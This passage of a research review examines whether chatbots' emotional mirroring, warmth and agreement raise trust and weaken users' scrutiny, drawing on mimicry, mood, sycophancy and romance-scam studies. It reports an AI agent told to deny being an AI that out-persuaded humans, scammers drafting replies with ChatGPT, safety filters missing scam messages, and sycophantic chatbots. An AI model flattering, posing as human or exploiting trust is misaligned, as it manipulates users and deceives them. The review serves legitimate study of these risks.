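On this view, experimenters have been comparing "two contrasting treatments", one that may please people and one that may put them off. When Casasanto and colleagues used a virtual partner with natural head movements as the baseline, mirroring did not do significantly better.

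Trzmielewska, Duras and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Control Condition Design in Mimicry–Liking Link Research*, studied the problem with 538 Polish students. Each had a seven-minute interview with a confederate who behaved in one of five ways, then rated how much they liked the confederate.

| What the confederate did | Students | Median liking, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Copied every second movement, two seconds later | 235 | 5.86 |
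| Moved naturally without copying | 81 | 5.71 |
| Had no instructions about movement | 74 | 5.71 |
| Snapped fingers or rotated a pen for part of the time | 72 | 5.43 |
| Sat still | 76 | 4.79 |

Students liked the mimics significantly more than the confederates who sat still or fidgeted, but not significantly more than those who moved naturally or had no instructions. They rated mimics 1.07 points higher than confederates who sat still, and rated confederates who behaved normally 0.92 points higher. Most of the apparent benefit of mimicry therefore came from students liking the still confederates less. The comparison isn't perfect, because confederates without instructions may have naturally copied the students a little, and two different students ran that part of the experiment separately.

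Trzmielewska and colleagues also pooled 18 comparisons from earlier studies and found an average effect on liking of 0.85 standard deviations. The simple average is about 1.0 in the 11 comparisons that mainly used a motionless or blank-faced partner as the control, and about 0.56 in the seven that used a partner who moved without copying. Both averages may be too high, because some figures were converted from a statistic that ignores the direction of an effect. Still, the second average suggests that the control partner's stiffness doesn't explain the whole effect.

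The tipping study is also hard to explain as a penalty for coldness. The waitress was friendly to the customers she didn't copy, and in a second experiment by van Baaren and colleagues, repeating orders also raised tips above the average measured before the study began. Coldness could explain the hotel result much more easily. Guests who heard little but "yes", "clear" and "done" rated the hotel and their willingness to return at an average of 3.08, on a scale with a midpoint of 4. They had chosen this hotel themselves and had only just checked in, so the low score looks like a reaction to a curt receptionist.

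### How large the effect might be

Most of these experiments were small. Chartrand and Bargh had 72 participants, so their estimate of 0.56 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.0. An 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 would require about 350 people, several times as many as in a typical mimicry experiment. Statistically significant results from small experiments also tend to overestimate the effect, because only large estimates reach significance. Kulesza, Muniak and colleagues acknowledge that their first law-firm experiment was too small to reliably detect an effect of the size it found.

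Research on interpersonal synchrony, a related behaviour, gives some idea of how much the estimates might shrink. Synchrony means moving at the same time as someone else, as in marching or dancing, whereas a mimic follows after a delay. Rennung and Göritz (2016), in *Prosocial Consequences of Interpersonal Synchrony*, combined 60 experiments. Synchrony improved people's attitudes to each other by 0.49 standard deviations and increased helpful or cooperative behaviour by 0.45. The figure for behaviour fell to 0.31 after they allowed for missing studies with weak results. In the nine behaviour experiments where the experimenters did not know the hypothesis or which group a participant was in, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

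Atwood, Schachner and Mehr (2022), in *Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research*, argue that expectations may account for much of the effect. They described a well-known synchrony experiment to 216 people who had not taken part in it, and asked them to predict how the participants would feel. The predictions matched the published results, including the lack of any effect on happiness. The researchers also cite an older review of 345 studies, which put the average effect of experimenters' expectations at 0.70 standard deviations, larger than the effect on liking in Chartrand and Bargh's experiment.

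This criticism applies only in part to mimicry. People who walk in step know that they are doing it, but most people don't notice when someone copies them, so their own expectations should matter less. Atwood and colleagues accept that other research supports a benefit from imitation. The mimic's expectations are harder to rule out, because anyone who deliberately copies another person knows they are doing it, though the shop and hotel employees did not know the hypotheses.

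The pooled figure of 0.85 is therefore probably a poor estimate of how much copying adds to the effect of ordinary friendly behaviour. The true effect may be a few tenths of a standard deviation, or close to zero. There is stronger evidence that people respond less favourably to someone who is stiff or curt.

### What carries over to text

None of these experiments tested emotional mirroring as a chatbot would do it, by naming a feeling and responding to it. Chartrand and Bargh, Bretter and colleagues, Rauchbauer and colleagues, and Trzmielewska and colleagues all studied posture and movement. The waitress, the receptionist and the online recruiters copied words about food, bookings and terms of employment. The shop clerk repeated the description of the fault when people complained about a broken television, but didn't mention the annoyance they probably felt. The lawyer came closest because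 she mirrored the client's tone of voice, which conveys emotion. But she also repeated and paraphrased the client's words, so the experiments can't show whether reflecting the client's emotion made any difference.

Only the findings on wording could carry over directly to AI models, and even these fit imperfectly. Van Baaren found that exact repetition earned more than paraphrase, but verbal attunement is mostly paraphrase. Experimenters also try to keep the copying unnoticed, and Trzmielewska and colleagues excluded 17 people who guessed the purpose of the study. Users, however, can read a sympathetic sentence on a screen and choose to distrust it.

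Responsiveness may carry over to chatbots better. In *How video calls affect mimicry and trust during interactions*, Diana, Juárez-Mora and colleagues (2023) had people play an investment game with a confederate and measured trust by how much money they sent. People sent less after watching a recording of the confederate than after a live video call or a meeting in person. Only 20 people completed the experiment properly, but the result fits the low ratings for confederates who sat still and staff who gave one-word answers. People seem to trust a partner more when the partner visibly reacts to them, and a chatbot can react to what a user has said without mentioning feelings.

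An evaluator who compared a sympathetic chatbot with a flat one would therefore repeat the mistake of using a motionless confederate as the comparison. It would be fairer to compare the sympathetic chatbot with one that is attentive but unemotional. Its reply to the worried saver might begin, "You have £40,000 in savings and want to know whether a crash could affect it." If savers trusted that chatbot as much as one that said how exhausting their week must have been, the emotional mirroring would have added nothing to their trust.

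## Experiments on whether mirroring lowers scrutiny

The third link, that trust lowers scrutiny, is the least tested of the five. A saver who trusts a sympathetic assistant, for example, may still read the document that lists the charges. No published experiment seems to have measured how often people check a speaker's claims after the speaker has reflected their feelings back to them. The nearest evidence comes from research on character judgments, lie detection, mood and the checking of chatbots' answers.

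### Bad news about a mimic

Bocian, Myslinska Szarek and colleagues (2022) tested how people respond to bad news about someone who has copied their expressions (*The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments*). In the first of three experiments, 653 Polish participants thought they were on a live video call with a woman who would guess their emotions. Through headphones, they heard prompts to show anger, surprise and other basic emotions. The woman was an actress in a recording timed to match the prompts. For some participants she made each expression just after they did, and for the rest her face stayed still.

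Participants then read an assessment of the woman, supposedly by her supervisor. One version praised her for always admitting when she was late, another did not mention her honesty, and a third reported that she had altered a job sheet to hide her lateness. Participants rated her on five traits, including fairness and trustworthiness, from 1 to 7.

| Supervisor's report | Copied expressions | Still face | Gap in points | Gap in standard deviations |
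|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5.77 | 5.18 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Neutral | 5.04 | 3.98 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Dishonest | 3.59 | 2.53 | 1.06 | 0.74 |

The standardised effect of copying was smaller after the dishonest report than after the neutral one, but only because participants' ratings varied more. The dishonest report lowered the woman's rating by 1.45 points whether or not she had copied the participant. People who had been copied therefore took the bad news fully into account, but they started from a higher opinion of her. A saver who reacted this way would mark a sympathetic assistant down for hiding a charge as much as other people would, but would still have a higher opinion of it than they did.

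Part of the gap may be a penalty for the still face seeming unfriendly, as with the motionless confederates in earlier experiments. Bocian and colleagues also note that copying can look like cooperation, which people regard as morally good. The researchers gave participants the damaging information, so participants did not have to look for it. Behaviour also may not follow ratings like these. *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* (Hale and Hamilton, 2016) found that mimicry by avatars did not affect trust in a maze task.

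The other two experiments used similarity rather than mimicry to create liking. British participants answered 17 questions about their preferences, such as coffee or tea, and then saw answers from an employee who agreed or disagreed with them on 14. In the second experiment, 601 people read the supervisor's report first and then rated the similar employee only slightly higher than the dissimilar one (4.08 versus 3.80). The report's effect was 46 times as large as the effect of similarity.

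In the third experiment, all 398 participants read the dishonest report, either before or after seeing the preferences. Among those who saw the preferences first, similarity initially raised the rating from 4.37 to 4.95, but this advantage disappeared after they read the report. Among those who read the report first, similarity made no difference. The order did affect how much ratings changed. They fell by 2.11 points when the report came second, but rose by only 0.68 when the preferences came second, about equally for similar and dissimilar employees.

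This might suggest that an early warning about an assistant's sales target would protect savers, but Bocian and colleagues never tested a warning given before the mimicry. The advantage from similarity disappeared after the dishonest report in the third experiment, but the advantage from copying remained after the report in the first.

### Copying and lie detection

Stel and colleagues (2009), in *You Want to Know the Truth?*, had people lie or tell the truth to observers, who either copied the speaker's facial expressions and movements or did not. Those who copied were worse at judging both whether the speaker was truthful and what the speaker felt. A liar may display a feeling they don't have, and an observer who copies the display may be misled.

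In this experiment, the people who had to judge did the copying, so the result does not show that being mirrored makes people gullible. The equivalent in a chat is a user who adopts the assistant's tone, perhaps by answering its gentle concern in the same confiding style. A user whose feelings the assistant reflects is being copied instead. Being mirrored might encourage users to mirror back and so become more gullible, but Stel and colleagues did not test this.

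Experiments have found that being copied affects people's own honesty, but not in a consistent direction. A later paper that reused the title, *You Want to Know the Truth? Then Don't Mimic!*, found in two small experiments that people were more willing to cheat someone who had copied their words or movements. Guéguen found that being copied made people more honest. Neither result shows whether the people copied believed what the mimic told them.

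Deceivers may also copy more, or less, than honest people do. Van Der Zee, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *A liar and a copycat*, attached motion sensors to pairs of students while one interviewed the other. In their first experiment, with 43 pairs, the person answering questions gave three accounts:

- a true account of a chat with another student
- an account of solving a puzzle that concealed how they had cheated, which was the easy lie
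- an invented account of playing the board game Cluedo, which half of them had to tell in reverse order.

The pairs' movements were more alike during the invented stories than during the truthful account, by 0.58 standard deviations for the forward version and 0.98 for the reversed one. But they were less alike during the easy lie than during the truthful account. A second experiment, with 42 pairs and no forward version of the story, showed the same pattern. Coordination therefore rose with the difficulty of the task rather than with deception itself. Van Der Zee and colleagues suggest that a hard lie uses up attention, so people rely more on automatic habits such as mimicry. Their measure can't show which person was following the other.

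The interviewers in the first experiment spotted 57 per cent of the reversed stories but only 16 per cent of the easy lies, so they were more accurate when the two people moved more alike. The reversed stories were harder lies to tell and probably sounded less convincing, so coordination may not have helped, but there is no sign that it made the interviewers less critical. The proposed explanation depends on the limits of human attention, so it gives no reason to expect that a chatbot would mirror more when deceiving someone.

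### Mood and gullibility

Mirroring could also lower scrutiny by making people feel better. Forgas and East reported in *On being happy and gullible* (2008) that a good mood made people less sceptical and worse at detecting deception, while a bad mood did the opposite. Forgas describes the experiment in *On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust*. Participants watched a film chosen to alter their mood, then clips of people denying a theft. Half of the speakers were lying, and all of them stood to win cinema tickets if viewers believed them. Only viewers in a bad mood detected the lies more often than chance. Because viewers in a neutral mood did not, the result is stronger evidence that a bad mood improves judgment than that a good mood impairs it.

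Forgas and colleagues found a similar pattern in other tasks. People in a good mood saw more meaning in random strings of New Age phrases and psychological jargon, read them faster and remembered them less well. In another experiment, students saw a stranger interrupt a lecture. A week later, the researchers altered the students' moods and asked leading questions, such as whether they had seen the intruder in the brown coat, though there had been no brown coat. A bad mood almost completely protected students from adding these false details to their memories.

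Forgas's explanation is that a bad mood acts as a mild alarm and makes people attend to details, while a good mood signals safety and encourages shortcuts. *The influence of affective states on the process of lie detection* predicts more specifically that sad people attend more to what a speaker says and happy people more to nonverbal cues. People detect lies better when they concentrate on what is said. If happy people do worse because they watch the speaker's face, they should be safer reading a chatbot's text than talking to someone face to face.

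The theory could predict that emotional mirroring either raises or lowers scrutiny. "This has been weighing on you all week" might comfort the saver, who would then read less carefully, or it might keep their attention on the crash, which should make them read more carefully. An experimenter would have to measure the saver's mood after the reply to know which had happened.

The connection between mood and gullibility is also less consistent outside Forgas's experiments. *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* found that people who reported stronger emotions were more likely to believe false headlines, whether those emotions were positive or negative. *Emotions in misinformation studies* (Lühring, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with 422 people in Austria and headlines about COVID-19, and found no association between people's feelings over the previous few days and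 their ability to tell real news from false. These results don't directly contradict Forgas's, because both papers measured moods that people already had, whereas Forgas and colleagues induced them. But given these results, it isn't safe to assume that cheering someone up makes them easier to fool about money.

### Trust and checking

Researchers who study automation often treat checking as a sign of distrust. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* lists checking as a relatively objective measure of trust, but notes that people also weigh the time and effort it takes. Evidence from human teams gives some support to this view. *Trust then talk or talk then trust?* cites a study by Langfred in which members of groups with more trust monitored each other less.

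The evidence on chatbots conflicts. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them students who used chatbots every day. Two-thirds agreed that they double-checked a chatbot's information before acting on it. The correlation between trust and checking was 0.01, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. But Pyae measured each with a single question, and people may overstate how much they check. When Pyae excluded five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation fell to −0.12 and the lower bound of the interval to −0.28. People who trust chatbots more may therefore still check somewhat less.

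In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants six factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot suggested an answer to each, and half of its answers were wrong. Participants could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited. About half of the participants used a warm chatbot, which gave the same information but opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and friendly remarks.

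In a study by Yazan and colleagues, participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other websites. This is the best evidence for the third link, but the researchers did not try to change anyone's trust, and they measured it only after the task. People who seldom check things may simply be more trusting in general. Habit mattered, since 82 participants consulted ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did.

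The chatbot's warmth had no clear effect on checking, but the result is very imprecise. The estimates are compatible with anything from a 90 per cent cut in the odds of visiting an ordinary website to a tripling of them. When the chatbot was wrong, warmth did seem to make participants more likely to settle on its answer. It roughly doubled the odds, though the confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 3.9. Participants with the warm chatbot did not get significantly fewer of these questions right, and the effect on agreement was no longer statistically significant when Yazan and colleagues included the chatbot's correct answers (p = 0.08).

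If the effect on agreement is real, warmth can influence even people who check what a chatbot says. Yazan and colleagues suggest that it makes people slightly more likely to side with the chatbot when sources conflict. This resembles Bocian and colleagues' first experiment, where copying improved people's opinion of the woman without making them ignore the evidence against her. However, the chatbot's cheerfulness was not emotional mirroring, because the participants had expressed no feelings that it could reflect. "Amazing question!" is closer to flattery.

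The setting may also have encouraged checking. Every question came with a search button, and participants knew that the extension was recording the pages they opened. They could earn only 10 pence a question, though. *In Trust We Trust*, a philosophical paper, argues that people trust readily when little depends on it and become warier as the stakes rise, especially if the speaker could gain by misleading them. A saver with £40,000 might therefore be more careful than someone answering a quiz, provided the saver suspected that the assistant had something to sell.

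### How to measure scrutiny

A direct test would randomly assign people with a real worry to a chatbot that mirrors that worry or to one that is attentive but unemotional. Both chatbots would give the same facts and the same planted errors, such as a claim that deposit insurance covers an investment fund. The experimenter would record which facts people looked up, what questions they asked, and which errors they caught.

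To measure scrutiny, an experimenter needs to know how often people catch the AI's errors and how often they reject true statements, because a person can catch every error by rejecting everything. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) measured the errors people caught by scoring them separately on the AI's wrong answers. Counting the pages people open would not be enough. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate, while those who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate.

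Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such judgments, separately measures how well people tell true statements from false ones and how readily they accept statements in general. It converts each rejection rate to a z-score, its position on a standard normal curve. Sensitivity (d′) is the z-score for false statements minus the z-score for true ones. Response bias (c) is minus half the sum of the two z-scores, so a higher value means that people accept more of what they read. The figures below are invented.

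| Chatbot | False statements rejected | True statements rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive but unemotional | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Mirroring, users more accepting | 40% | 9% | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| Mirroring, users less discerning | 40% | 37% | 0.08 | 0.29 |

Users of each mirroring chatbot catch 40 per cent of the errors. The more accepting users can still tell true from false as well as anyone, but need stronger grounds before they object. The less discerning users object about as readily as users of the unemotional chatbot, but almost at random. Bocian and colleagues' first experiment hints at greater acceptance, while Forgas's account of good moods predicts poorer discernment. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a quiz experiment that used this method to study a chatbot's politeness, and researchers could adapt it to emotional mirroring.

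*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) describes well-calibrated vigilance as scrutiny in proportion to how unreliable a claim is likely to be, so more checking isn't always better. An experimenter could test for this calibration by giving some people a chatbot that makes few errors and others one that makes many, with a mirroring and an unemotional version of each. If people checked the unreliable chatbot more than the reliable one only when the chatbots were unemotional, mirroring would have made them less responsive to signs of unreliability.

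Checking should also take effort in the test, as it does in ordinary life. The experimenter should pay people according to how well their decisions turn out and shouldn't remind them to check. In the savings example, the experimenter could record whether people open the document listing the £800 charge before they transfer the money.

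## Experiments with avatars and chatbots that mirror or show warmth

A person who mimics someone may also act warmer in other ways, so some researchers have programmed computers to do the copying. A program can repeat each movement after a fixed delay and keep everything else the same. Experiments with chatbots are closer to the savings example than experiments with waitresses and receptionists, since the sympathy comes as text on a screen. Most of these experiments measured how much people liked or trusted the system, or how well they felt it understood them. Only a few recorded whether people did what it asked.

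### Avatars that copy head movements

Bailenson and Yee (2005), in *Digital Chameleons*, were the first to show that a computer-controlled figure could influence people by copying their movements. Students wearing virtual-reality headsets listened to the figure talk for just over three minutes about a proposed campus security policy. For half of them, the figure's head repeated their own head movements four seconds later. For the rest, it repeated another participant's recorded movements, so both groups saw natural human motion. The students whose movements it copied found it more persuasive and rated it more positively. Jarrett (2005), in *Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too*, reports that they knew the figure was a computer program.

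The recorded movements are a much better comparison than a confederate who sits still, but excluding the students who noticed the copying may have exaggerated the result. Jarrett reports that eight of the 69 students noticed it and that Bailenson and Yee left them out of the analysis. Only about 35 students were mimicked, so the exclusion removed nearly a quarter of that group. These were its most alert members, and nobody comparable was removed from the other group.

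Copying can also make a program seem human. In *Detecting digital chameleons*, Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008) gave pairs of people a simplified Turing test in which they had to identify the other human from a single kind of movement. When the computer copied their own movements, they did worse than chance. In a second experiment, people noticed the copying more often when the figure moved like a mirror image than when it moved in the same direction as they did.

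The effect of being copied may depend on the person's gender. In *Virtual Interpersonal Touch and Digital Chameleons*, Bailenson and Yee (2007) had 90 students in same-sex pairs shake hands through a motorised joystick and then negotiate a lease. One student in each pair unknowingly received a recording of their own handshake instead of their partner's. Among these students, men liked their partner more than women did.

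Two experiments by Hale and Hamilton, who found no effect on trust in their maze task, give more reason for doubt. In the first, 50 people took turns describing photographs with each of two avatars. One avatar copied their head and torso movements, after one second for half of the participants and three seconds for the others, while the other avatar used recorded movements. People felt more rapport with the avatar that copied them (p = 0.02), but the evidence was weak. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was only about three to one in favour of an effect. Copying had no significant effect on trust, perceived similarity, closeness or how smoothly the conversation went.

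Hale and Hamilton then tried to repeat the result on rapport, with their methods and analysis fixed in advance. Forty people from European or East Asian backgrounds each met four avatars, two of which copied them. Copying did not significantly affect liking, rapport or trust. In the maze, people did not approach the copying avatars or follow their advice significantly more often. The experiment had a 99 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the first experiment's effect on rapport. A smaller effect is still possible, because some of the Bayes factors favoured no effect by less than two to one.

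People noticed the copying more often when the delay was short:

| Experiment | Delay | People copied | Noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailenson and Yee, 2005 | 4 seconds | about 35 | 8 |
| Hale and Hamilton, first | 1 second | 36 | 11 |
| Hale and Hamilton, first | 3 seconds | 26 | 1 |
| Hale and Hamilton, second | 3 seconds | 48 | 8 |

Participants in Hale and Hamilton's second experiment met two copying avatars instead of one, which may be why more of them noticed the copying at the same delay. Hale and Hamilton also say that other researchers have not consistently replicated the 2005 result. The avatar in the 2005 experiment made an argument, while theirs described photographs, so copying might help specifically with persuasion. But copying made no clear difference to whether participants followed an avatar's advice in a maze, which is also a response to persuasion.

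### Attentive words and copied movement

In *Listening and Mirroring*, Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested verbal attunement and copied movement in the same conversations. Twenty people each had four spoken conversations in virtual reality with a counsellor whose words came from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The counsellor asked moderately personal questions from a list that psychologists use to help strangers become friends. In two conversations, it copied the participant's smiles, lowered brows, head tilts and slouching, usually after two to four seconds.

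The researchers also varied the language. In the attuned version, they instructed the model to reflect each answer briefly, recognise the feeling or value behind it, and offer validation and some reassurance. The neutral version acknowledged the answer and asked a relevant follow-up question in professional language. Because it was attentive but unemotional, it is close to the fair comparison for a sympathetic chatbot.

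Attuned language raised the counsellor's average empathy score from 44.4 to 51.3 (p = 0.013). Copying raised it from 46.5 to 49.2, which could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Almost all of that small rise came from the neutral conversations, and copying added less than a point when the language was already attuned. Copying may have made the counsellor seem more human, but that result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

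The experiment had 20 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit from copying. Some people did nothing that the system could copy, and the animation was imperfect. One participant called a head movement "a bit eerie". Among women, the counsellor scored higher the more time it spent copying them, but this correlation comes from 16 conversations with eight women.

The effect of language is clearer, but it is hard to say which part of the attuned language produced it. One participant liked hearing their feelings reflected back, but also felt "seen" because the counsellor expressed appreciation and "used specific words I used". Repeating someone's words requires attention but no mention of emotion. Some people also found the neutral counsellor cold, and one called it "interrogative", so part of the difference may again come from dislike of the neutral version. Gomez and colleagues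 measured perceived empathy but not trust or compliance. The participant who felt seen said it encouraged them to be more open, and such openness could give a manipulative system information to exploit.

Similar results exist for text. Gomez and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and Sundar in which people preferred a health-advice chatbot that expressed sympathy or empathy to one that gave unemotional advice.

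### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

A single conversation can't show whether people tire of a warm chatbot or grow attached to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to one for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They chose participants to match the national census. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered a final survey a month later, for a total of 3,534 participants.

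Kirk and colleagues controlled the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that strengthens a trait when added and weakens it when subtracted. The model was Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights anyone can download and modify. A multiplier called λ set the dose:

- At λ = 0, the model behaved as usual.
- At λ = +1, the researchers added one full copy of the vector, which made the model as friendly as any version in the trial.
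- At λ = −1, they subtracted one copy, which made it cold and formal.

They tested five versions: the two extremes and three in between. They adjusted warmth through λ rather than through written instructions because a participant can persuade a model to ignore its instructions, and it is hard to write an instruction for exactly half as much warmth. In a check with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, and the replies stayed coherent.

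Kirk and colleagues trained the vector to produce humour, a distinct personality, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, disclosures about the AI itself and signs of interest in the user. The trial therefore shows how people respond to a chatbot that behaves like a friend, and emotional mirroring is at most one part of that behaviour.

The table compares people whose chatbot had a positive λ with people whose chatbot had a negative one. All ratings are averages over the month, on scales of 0 to 100.

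| What participants rated | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Felt understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sad when conversations ended ("separation distress") | +6.0 |
| Relied on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfortable sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |

People felt that the friendlier chatbot understood them better, but they did not find it more useful. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, this looks more like a gain in perceived benevolence than in perceived ability. The differences may also overstate the effect of friendliness, because the researchers had deliberately made the comparison group's chatbots cold. Some people seem to have minded the coldness. Participants could say goodbye to their chatbot at the end of the trial. Of those who did so with the coldest version, 15.8 per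 cent felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions.

Reliance is the measure closest to compliance because it includes acting on the chatbot's advice. It also covers using the chatbot's information and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. Friendliness increased reliance only slightly, and the subject of the conversation mattered more. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British policy debates, and those with personal topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance. The gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Part of it is unsurprising, since discussing a quarrel with a sister yields more advice to act on than discussing transport policy. Still, people who bring their worries to a chatbot seem to come to rely on it even when it isn't especially friendly.

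After the first conversation, people rated the friendlier chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points, because ratings of the friendlier chatbots had slowly fallen while ratings of the colder ones had risen. People also felt less understood over time, and this feeling declined faster with the friendlier chatbots. These results do not support the idea that mirroring should gain more trust from people who have talked to the same chatbot for months, although Kirk and colleagues did not measure trust directly. Companies that train chatbots on ratings of single conversations will overestimate how much people keep enjoying the warmth.

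One sign of attachment, sadness at the end of conversations, by contrast rose over the month, most of all in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The rise was steeper with the friendlier chatbots. People who had used them for the month were also more interested in future AI companionship, by 5.8 points, while a single conversation with one made no significant difference a month later. Of all participants, 44 per cent said goodbye to their chatbot, although doing so took time. People were about twice as likely to do this after a month as after one conversation, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned them to the longer or shorter trial.

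Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" that has separated from "liking", a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence. By their classification, 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a friendlier chatbot rather than a colder one. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, they estimate one in every 11. A month of friendly conversation did not measurably improve participants' emotional or social health.

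These results show that warmth can bring people back to a chatbot, which matters if its hidden goal is to make users dependent. They don't show that warmth leads people into bad decisions. The researchers didn't instruct this chatbot to sell anything, as others have done in trials of models with hidden goals, and they didn't measure whether participants checked what it told them.

### Romance scams

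Scammers use warmth to manipulate people. In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five scam victims and 145 insiders of the criminal compounds in Southeast Asia that run many of these scams. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of whom had been victims of human trafficking.

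In a scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff only found victims and won their trust. They worked from scripts, mirrored victims' interests and values, and dropped people who were poor or persistently doubtful. One trafficking survivor described being trained to give the target "emotional value". Once a victim trusted them, the staff had to hand the conversation to a senior specialist, who extracted the money. The gangs therefore consider exploiting trust too delicate a job for most of their workers.

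Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 of the insiders after mid-2024, and all of them reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers pasted in a victim's messages to get a draft reply, or used it to translate their own messages or adjust the tone. None of the insiders described a compound that had fully automated building trust. They said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for access to a model.

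To test whether a model could do this work, the researchers ran a week-long experiment on WhatsApp. They told participants they would chat with two people for at least 15 minutes a day each. One partner was in fact an AI agent built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It sent short messages after realistic delays, added small typing errors and had instructions to deny being an AI. The other partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. Both tried to build a platonic friendship through emotional support, and on the seventh day both asked the participant to install a harmless app.

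Twenty-two of the 32 people who enrolled finished the week. The AI persuaded 46 per cent of them to install its app, while the human partners persuaded 18 per cent. Participants also trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007). The AI's lead was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection, and was not statistically significant on the questions about reliability (p = 0.076). This resembles Kirk and colleagues' finding that friendliness made a chatbot seem more understanding but no more helpful.

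The compliance result is striking but uncertain. If both percentages refer to all 22 people, about ten installed the AI's app and about four installed the human's. Each person dealt with both partners, so the standard test compares the number who complied only with the AI to the number who complied only with the human. A difference of six people is significant on that test only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, and some participants may have had more use for one than the other.

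It is also unclear what made the AI more persuasive. One participant called it "a very good listener" who made them feel "heard and understood", which suggests that verbal attunement helped. But participants sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the AI, so they also knew it better by the end of the week. It may have been more available, more talkative or more curious than an employee doing this as part of their job. Gressel and colleagues did not test an AI that was equally attentive but less sympathetic. They point out that real scammers have months of practice and are desperate to succeed, so the human partners probably performed worse than a criminal gang would.

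Participants believed that both partners were human. The experiment therefore shows what an AI can gain by posing as a friend, but it is weak evidence about savers who know that the assistant is a machine. An installed app also costs much less than £800 a year.

Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used safety filters, which flagged none of them. Each message looked like ordinary kindness. A message like "that sounds exhausting" contains no harmful content for a filter to detect, even when a scammer writes it.

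### Agreement and its effect on judgment

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on the effects of sycophancy, with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel or awkward episode, such as excluding someone, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, people whose chatbot had taken their side were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

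Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot also trusted it more. Ratings of its competence were 8 per cent higher than in the comparison group, and ratings of its moral character 9 per cent higher. They were 13 per cent more willing to use it again for similar questions. Many called it objective or fair.

One chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the comparison chatbot to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes both sets of instructions. Some of the difference in trust must come from people's dislike of a chatbot that told them they had behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people tended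 to read neutral replies as approval.

Another of the experiments tested agreement and warmth separately. The 804 participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute, such as one about household chores, and read an AI's reply. The reply either took their side or did not, and its style was either warm and personal or neutral and machine-like. Agreement raised participants' belief that they were right by about two points on a seven-point scale. The warm style had no significant effect on that belief or on their willingness to make amends.

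This suggests that a friendly tone does little to change people's minds without some content to go with it. Agreement is limited as a tool of manipulation, though, because it pushes people further in a direction they already favour. An assistant trying to sell a fund could not simply agree with a saver who wanted to leave their money where it was. But such savers often have mixed feelings. The assistant could endorse the saver's fear of a crash and ignore their reluctance to pay charges, and the saver might feel perfectly understood.

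### What changes when people know it is an AI

Many proposals for protecting users depend on telling them that they are talking to a machine. Cheng and colleagues tested this approach with 801 people, who read the same kinds of AI-written reply to the same disputes. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had.

The label affected how people saw the adviser. On a scale of 0 to 7, those who believed a human had replied rated the adviser 1.09 points higher on moral character and 0.56 higher on competence. Cheng and colleagues did not ask directly about empathy, but the moral character ratings covered whether the adviser was considerate, genuine and full of goodwill, which is close to whether the adviser cares. The same words therefore seem less caring when people believe a machine wrote them.

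Sycophantic replies made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise, and the effect was about the same whether the replies were labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Cheng and colleagues cite a similar finding by Gallegos and colleagues that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

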